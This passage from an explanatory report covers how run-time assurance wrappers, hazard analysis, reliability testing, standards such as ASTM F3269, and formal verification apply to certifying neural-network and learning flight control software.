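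A false sensor value could likewise make a wrapper around learning software override a safe command. Designers can reduce this danger, as Airbus did, by restricting interventions where a mistake would be most serious. But a wrapper that prevents collisions with the ground has to intervene near the ground, where such a restriction would apply. The accident does not show how often a wrapper around learning software would make this mistake.

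### A hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* looks for such failures in a planned formation flight. A neural network would fly the wingman, an X-62A or a Learjet, and a safety filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence. The aircraft's safety trips, which the analysis calls an envelope monitor, could still hand control to the safety pilot.

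The method starts with the losses to avoid. The team listed five, from death or injury to a failed mission, and six hazards that could lead to them. They also collected 14 common scenarios, such as a loss of GPS, that could cause these hazards. They then drew a diagram of every command and every piece of information that passed between the people, aircraft and computers. For each signal, they asked whether it would be unsafe to:

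- send it in the wrong situation
- fail to send it when needed
- send it too early or too late
- continue it for too long or stop it too soon

Each "yes" identified an unsafe control action. The team worked out how each action could happen and wrote requirements to prevent it or limit the harm. The method can reveal accidents in which every component does what its designers specified, as the flight control computers on Flight 72 did.

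One problem was that the filter had no requirement to avoid jet wash. It was designed around distance from the lead aircraft and the geofence, so a manoeuvre that satisfied both limits could take the wingman into the lead's jet wash, where it might lose control. The analysis puts jet wash outside the filter's scope and makes the safety pilot responsible for avoiding it. It also proposes training the network to stay at least 50 feet from the lead's path over the past minute, although the filter would not enforce this. An unmanned aircraft in service would have no safety pilot on board, so designers would have to add the limit to the wrapper or accept the risk.

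Wrong sensor data could come from either aircraft, since the wingman relies on position reports from the lead. If the lead is flying at 200 m/s, a report half a second old puts it 100 m from its true position. The team required the lead to measure each report's values at the same moment, and the wingman to tolerate small delays. Both aircraft should also check that the values are reasonable. Comparing them with recent values could catch a jump from 2.3 to 50.6 degrees but might miss a slow drift. Correct data can also be dangerous if its units are misread. If the filter commands a speed of 400 feet per second and the receiving computer treats the number as knots, the aircraft will try to fly 1.7 times as fast as intended.

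A filter that solves an optimisation problem in every cycle is particularly at risk of finishing late. The analysis requires the filter to finish within part of the available time and to keep the same clock as the computer that receives its commands. It also covers whether enough time remains to record the data engineers want after the flight. In the earlier altitude example, the aircraft descended 5 m per cycle and levelled off 6 to 11 m above the floor, so a two-cycle delay could take it through the floor.

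A backup may be unable to keep the aircraft safe if the aircraft is already in an unrecoverable state when the wrapper starts, or if damage has weakened it. In the wingman test, the crew could create an unrecoverable state by turning the filter on too close to the lead aircraft or the geofence. The team therefore added a check before activation, and assumed that the crew would change the geofence only while the safety pilot was flying. If the filter cannot find a safe command in flight, it must alert the pilot. This is better than failing silently, but it leaves the pilot with the hardest situations and little time to resolve them.

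Two protections can also conflict. A hard turn away from the lead might exceed a limit of the envelope monitor, which would disconnect both the neural network and the filter. The aircraft would lose its automatic collision protection in the middle of the turn. The team required the filter to stay within the monitor's limits, even with sensor noise, but left the size of the margin to be decided later. A larger margin makes a conflict less likely but reduces how hard the filter can turn the aircraft.

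Finally, a takeover can surprise the pilot. If the envelope monitor has handed over control but the display shows otherwise, the pilot may not know that nobody is flying the aircraft. The analysis requires a correct status display and, before every test, a briefing on the limits of the filter and the monitor.

The pilots of Flight 72 had a similar problem. They received false stall and overspeed warnings and a stream of fault messages, but none told them to switch off the air data from the faulty unit, the only action that would have prevented the first dive. In December 2008, another Qantas crew had the same sensor failure. This crew had new instructions from Airbus and switched off the data after 28 seconds. Clear instructions evidently helped, but 28 seconds is far too long for many of the dangers a wrapper has to handle.

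The wingman analysis gives engineers a detailed list of failures to design against, but many of its requirements rely on the safety pilot or on a "contingency plan" that still has to be written. The team also left the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms to be decided during design, so the analysis does not provide values of m and w for the risk calculation.

### What failure-free testing can establish

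One way to estimate m is to present the wrapper with many dangerous demands and count the misses. If the probability of a miss is m, the probability of getting through n independent demands without one is (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than m, engineers need enough demands to bring this probability down to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m) ≈ 3/m

| Claimed miss rate, at most | Demands needed without a miss |
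|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A single miss raises the number of demands needed to support the 1 in 10,000 claim to about 47,400. The wrapper's true miss rate also has to be lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, it would get through 29,956 demands without a miss only 5 percent of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it would do so about 74 percent of the time.

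The same rule applies to flight hours. A claim of at most one accident in 10 million hours requires about 30 million accident-free hours, and a claim of one in a billion requires about 3 billion. Butler and Finelli make a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure would take an average of 10 billion hours of testing, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

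Butler and Finelli also consider whether engineers could shorten the tests by fixing each fault and extrapolating from the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimate that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability levels engineers can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

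A wrapper makes testing easier because engineers can test separately how often the learning component makes a dangerous demand and how often the wrapper misses one. If the component flew for 3,000 hours without a dangerous demand, and the wrapper caught all of 30,000 artificial demands, the results would support a rate of one accident in 10 million hours. This assumes that the artificial demands are representative of real ones, including those caused by shared faults. Supporting the same rate through flight testing alone would take 30 million hours. Confidence in the combined claim would be about 90 percent, because either half could be wrong, and the rate would still be a hundred times above the one-in-a-billion target.

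The division also helps if engineers revise the component. They would need to repeat the 3,000 hours for the new version, but could keep the wrapper's results if the new version made similar kinds of demands. Software that learns in flight is harder to test this way because it may change throughout the 3,000 hours, and it may later make kinds of demands that the wrapper was never tested on.

Published flight tests are far too small to support either half of the claim. Guardrails kept the X-62A within its altitude and position limits in all 14 test points. If these were random, independent demands, the result would rule out only miss rates above about 19 percent. Each test point could include several attempts to cross a limit, but even ten independent attempts per test point would lower this figure only to about 2 percent. A human pilot, not a learned controller, made all the attempts.

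The Air Force reported 21 flights by the machine-learning pilots in the Air Combat Evolution programme, but not the number of safety trips. If the flights averaged two hours and the software never made a dangerous demand, they would support a claim of at most one such demand every 14 hours.

Simulation can provide enough encounters, since a computer could run 30,000 of them, each one minute long, in 500 hours, or about three weeks. But the result would apply only to the simulated aircraft and the kinds of faults engineers had thought to include. The ATSB considers it unrealistic to expect Airbus to have simulated several spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless it already suspected a problem.

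Even the airliner's service record supports only a limited claim. The A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with one accident of this kind. ATSB calculates a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the range recommended for failures this severe, nominally 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹. But with only one event, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, slightly above that range.

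## What regulators and standards accept from a wrapper

Flight hours alone cannot show that catastrophic failures will be as rare as aviation requires, so authorities also examine how developers specified, built and checked each part of an aircraft. A developer who wraps a learning component would like to do most of that work on the wrapper, because conventional methods work poorly on the component. Engineers disagree about whether authorities should accept this, and most current guidance does not cover software that learns in flight.

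### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards body ASTM has written a standard specifically for wrappers, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to any function that developers have not built to accepted aviation practice, whether or not it learns. ASTM calls this the complex function. It calls the trusted parts around it the input manager, safety monitor, switch and recovery function, and these correspond to Brat and Pai's four functions.

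The input manager rejects or marks impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees or the "not a number" results that the F-15 research code produced. It also uses known models of the aircraft's behavior to compare independent measurements. But the learning component's output goes through these checks only if the monitor examines it. If the monitor tracks only the aircraft's motion, the output can go straight to the switch, and an invalid command could reach the control surfaces before the motion revealed it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues report in *ASTM F3269* that the group revising the standard discussed whether the output should also pass through the input manager on its way to the switch.

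The designer has to set two boundaries. The outer one marks the limits of safe operation, and if the aircraft crosses it, the wrapper has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the backup takes over. In the altitude example, the outer boundary is the floor and the trigger threshold is about 100 m above it. The gap must leave enough time to detect the problem, choose and start a backup, switch to it and complete the recovery. Either boundary may move in flight, but ASTM warns that a moving boundary can be imprecise and may need an extra margin.

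ASTM also requires designers to work out where the wrapper can protect the aircraft at all. For each monitor, they find the set M of operating points at which they can show before the flight that it will detect misbehaviour. For each backup, they find the set R of points from which it can keep the aircraft safe. The coverage is then

coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

Suppose the backup can recover from any height of at least 100 m above the floor. One monitor uses a radar altimeter that works up to 750 m, and another uses a terrain map that is accurate enough only above 900 m. Together, the backup and monitors cover heights from 100 to 750 m and above 900 m. The learned autopilot is not allowed to fly the aircraft between 750 and 900 m, even though the backup would work there, unless the designers add a monitor that covers that range.

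All the trusted parts must meet the design assurance level that the safety assessment assigns to them. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, this is the level the complex function would otherwise have needed. If the function's failure could be catastrophic, the wrapper must meet Level A, the highest of the five levels.

ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts during switching, for example, but it only recommends that they keep false alarms to an acceptable rate and avoid rapid switching. It gives no figure for either recommendation. A wrapper that often intervenes unnecessarily could therefore meet the mandatory requirements.

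ASTM's wording also suits a switch better than a safety filter. It requires the output to come from exactly one source at a time, either the complex function or a backup. Guardrails does not fit because it mixes the pilot's command with the backup's. ASTM expects users to adapt the architecture, so a developer could propose a filter, but would have to explain how it met requirements written for a switch.

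### The 2021 edition and its status

The 2017 edition covered the "flight behavior" of unmanned aircraft. ASTM removed both restrictions from the title in 2021, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe uses that don't directly affect the flight path, such as a wrapper around an engine controller. But the extension to crewed aircraft is tentative. ASTM still describes the practice as developed with unmanned aircraft in mind and says it "may" apply to some aspects of crewed aircraft and ground systems.

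The new edition also allows several monitors. If one recommends a climb and another a turn, an arbitrator must choose a single response according to a priority scheme. The standard leaves that scheme to the designer. ASTM also added worked examples and aimed to let developers upgrade the complex function after the first approval with as little recertification as possible.

ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026, and GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, showed no later edition in June. Publication does not oblige any authority to accept the standard. An FAA software specialist helped write the revision, but the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, does not list F3269 among the industry standards for this work. The roadmap treats run-time assurance as a research topic.

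### Whether a wrapper can replace other assurance

ASTM presents run-time assurance as "an alternative to design-time assurance". Design-time assurance is the evidence that developers gather before flight to show that a function is correct. Developers cannot gather this evidence for some functions. For example, a company might want to use an automotive component with a long service record but be unable to obtain its source code. In ASTM's approach, trusted parts keep the output within bounds whatever the component does, so developers can gather evidence about those parts instead.

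Brat and Pai reply that the developer must show that the complete system is safe, including the component and the wrapper working together. The two may interact in hazardous ways that nobody predicted, and assuring the component gives a second layer of defence. They also cite ASTM's own recommendation against using a wrapper to compensate for a poorly designed complex function. Without assurance objectives for the function, they argue, nobody can judge whether its design is poor.

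The disagreement is narrower than the word "alternative" suggests, because ASTM also allows developers to combine the two kinds of assurance. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what remains in dispute with a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds a neural network that estimates cross-track and heading error, as TaxiNet does. A flight management system combines the estimates and commands the autopilot. A wrong estimate could be catastrophic, so the system needs Level A assurance.

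Under F3269, a developer could put a Level A wrapper around the networks, such as a monitor that checks the aircraft's position by GPS and a conventional controller that steers by the runway's radio beam. ASTM would recommend sensible design and testing of the networks but would not require evidence that they had been well trained.

Brat and Pai would require the same wrapper and also evidence about the networks. Paul and colleagues show what this evidence might be, using a framework called Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as another way to approve software that existing standards do not suit. A developer has to show three properties:

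- Intent: the requirements correctly and completely describe what the users want.
- Correctness: the software meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the software that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

One requirement for the runway networks is that the training images include every known natural variation that could affect the estimates. The developer must also keep the data for the final check separate from the data used in development. Test results for the publicly available networks on which the example is based show why such evidence matters. The table gives each network's mean squared error, summed over its two outputs, so lower is better.

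| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Even the network trained on all conditions does much worse at night. A developer who had to assure the network would discover this and could restrict the system to daylight or improve the training, but one who relied only on the mandatory parts of F3269 might learn it from the wrapper's interventions.

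Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because engineers cannot trace individual neurons to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could fail and require a remedy for each, either in the network or in the equipment that receives its output. They accept that a network can give a wrong answer for an ordinary image unlike any in its training data, and that requirements on the network may not be able to prevent this. Something like a wrapper is therefore still useful even when the network has been thoroughly assured.

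The example given of such a remedy is limited. It requires the flight management system to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. At ten cycles per second, an aircraft rolling at 60 m/s and pointing 3 degrees away from the centreline would move about 3 m sideways in the second this takes. If the three networks had learned from the same images, low sun might make them all give the same wrong position, which this check would miss. The version with no human supervisor would need a backup as well as an announcement.

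For this system, Brat and Pai have the better argument, because the wrapper has only seconds to act and the accident rate still depends on how often the networks put the aircraft in danger. ASTM's position is easier to defend for a drone over empty land. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone project in which the wrapper ends the flight if the aircraft crosses a geofence. If the learning component performs badly there, the operator may lose many drones, but the risk to people remains small.

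ARP4754A, a guideline for conventional aircraft development from the engineering association SAE International, lets designers split a function between independent parts. If failure of the whole function would be catastrophic, one part can be at Level A and the other as low as Level C, as long as the second part's errors alone could not have effects that require a higher level. A learned component at Level C inside a Level A wrapper would follow this pattern. The developer would still have to provide evidence about the component, though less than for Level A, and show that the wrapper was independent of it.

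### Learned and learning software in current guidance

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned AI", which is frozen, from "learning AI", which keeps learning in flight. Developers can assure learned AI before it enters service and repeat the process for each new version. They can't do this for learning AI, which creates new versions in flight, so the FAA expects any assurance to cover the learning process itself. The FAA suggests this may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

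In 2024, the FAA gave learning software a lower priority and expected it to stay in early research for more than three years. It thought authorities might agree on methods for highly critical learned software within three to five years. In the meantime, it wants developers to gain experience with less critical functions and small drones, where it thinks Level D may be enough even for some systems whose failure could cause a loss of control.

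The FAA also asks why a developer should not use the backup all the time if it can guarantee safety. In the altitude example, the backup is a pull-up, which cannot survey the ground. The question is harder to answer when the backup can do the whole job. A conventional controller could fly the undamaged F-15 well, so the learning software was worth adding only if it improved the handling after a failure. The roadmap's other questions about run-time assurance are whether designers have built the monitor's model correctly and how confident they can be in the backup.

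FAA-sponsored research has not removed these doubts. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026 and based on work done between 2021 and 2024, assessed run-time assurance as one way to reduce risk. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. The July 2026 report by Paul and colleagues, which does not represent FAA policy, is more specific but covers only networks trained before deployment. Its method checks the network after training and again on the computer that will run it, and neither check would cover changes made in flight.

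The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, in which software trains on labelled and unlabelled examples respectively. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation.

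These categories describe how software learns, not whether it stops learning before take-off. But the evidence EASA expects would be hard to provide for software that learns in flight. A 2026 EASA discussion paper lists configuration control, which normally means tracking exactly which version is in use, and a demonstration that the system works reliably throughout its declared operating domain. The F-15's network changed its weights eighty times a second, so a developer could control the version of the learning algorithm but not approve each set of weights in advance.

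SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a standard for frozen models trained on labelled examples, which explicitly excludes learning in service. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, also gives Level C as the highest level permitted for the machine-learning part. The Level A runway network would therefore be outside the standard's scope, although dividing the function under ARP4754A might bring the network down to Level C.

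That presentation gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after an earlier ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. A study of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Covering reinforcement learning would not necessarily permit learning in flight, since developers can use it in a simulator and then freeze the trained system.

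F3269 is more permissive than any of these because ASTM's argument applies whether or not the complex function is frozen. One of its examples, contributed by the FAA specialist, is an autopilot that improves by learning in flight. A wrapper protects the aircraft from unsafe manoeuvres, and a pilot can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. The example is in a non-mandatory appendix and relies on the pilot as its second backup. It shows how a developer might propose such a system, but does not guarantee that an authority would approve it.

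### Airworthiness of military aircraft

The US military uses its own airworthiness criteria, collected in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. In 2023, Rowanhill and colleagues examined how a neural network controller could satisfy these criteria with an active set invariance filter, which replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. They considered a network by itself difficult or impossible to certify under the handbook because it is complex and might continue to learn.

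One solution is to use the mathematics of the filter as an assurance argument, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. Where a criterion requires assurance about the controller's behaviour, the developer argues that the filter achieves the criterion's purpose even if the controller behaves incorrectly. The developer then needs evidence that the filter will always have a safe command to send, which requires an accurate model of the aircraft and a filter that finds the command in time.

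The handbook's criteria did not fit neatly, because they were written without this kind of filter in mind. For example, engineers normally calculate stability margins, such as the decibel figures from the F-15 flights, by treating the control loop as linear. A filter that passes most commands but changes those near a limit is not linear. The barrier proof shows that the aircraft stays within its limits, but not that it handles well or avoids the kind of bouncing that Guardrails caused near the altitude floor.

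An assurance argument therefore cannot meet every criterion with the same proof. It is a good way to present a new design to an airworthiness authority because it shows which claims the evidence has to support. The study explains how a developer might show compliance, but the authority would still have to judge the evidence for a particular aircraft.

### Proofs about a frozen network

Formal verification offers a different kind of evidence. Engineers prove before the flight that a network has some property for every input in a stated range, rather than limiting what the network can do in flight. This is possible only if the network is frozen and they can state the property precisely.

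Much of the early work used the neural networks that compress the ACAS Xu collision avoidance table. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues analysed 45 of these networks, each with 300 internal units. A unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes it on unchanged. If engineers know which case applies to every unit, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can check easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

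Reluplex can check a property of a neural network without trying every combination of its units' cases. It searches for an input that would violate the property, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise. If it rules out every possible violation, it has proved the property. One property was that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved several such properties and found inputs that violated others.

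These proofs cover single pieces of advice, but avoiding a collision depends on a whole sequence of advice. A network can therefore have many proven properties and still fail to prevent a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the two aircraft. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew straight, they found encounters that ended in a collision.

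Mandal and colleagues proved a property of the complete motion for their docking spacecraft, but only after shrinking the network and the range of starting positions. In a similar compromise, the runway alignment networks used images reduced from 32,768 pixels to 128 brightness values so that the verification tool Marabou could analyse the networks. A proof about such a network does not show whether the reduced image still contains enough information to find the centreline.

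Verification and a wrapper work best together when each covers errors the other would miss. For the runway network, engineers might prove that small changes in brightness never move the position estimate by more than half a metre, but this would not show that the original estimate was right. A GPS monitor could catch a large error whatever its cause, but would be too inaccurate to detect most small ones.

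For a learned controller, engineers could prove that every command is safe within a given range of speeds and altitudes. A monitor would check in flight that the aircraft was still in that range, and the backup would take over before it left. With this proof, the wrapper would intervene less often, and it would still protect the aircraft in conditions the proof did not cover. Engineers could also verify an assumption in the wrapper's own proof. For example, some filters require that a tiny change in the aircraft's state never makes the requested command jump.

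The combination works for software that developers update on the ground, because they can verify each new version and leave the wrapper unchanged. Software that learns in flight would need a new proof after every update. At the F-15 network's rate, each proof would have to finish within 12.5 milliseconds, whereas many of the original Reluplex proofs took hours. Newer tools are much faster, but if a proof failed, the aircraft would still need a safe controller at once. The developer would have to keep the last verified version ready or rely on the wrapper's backup.
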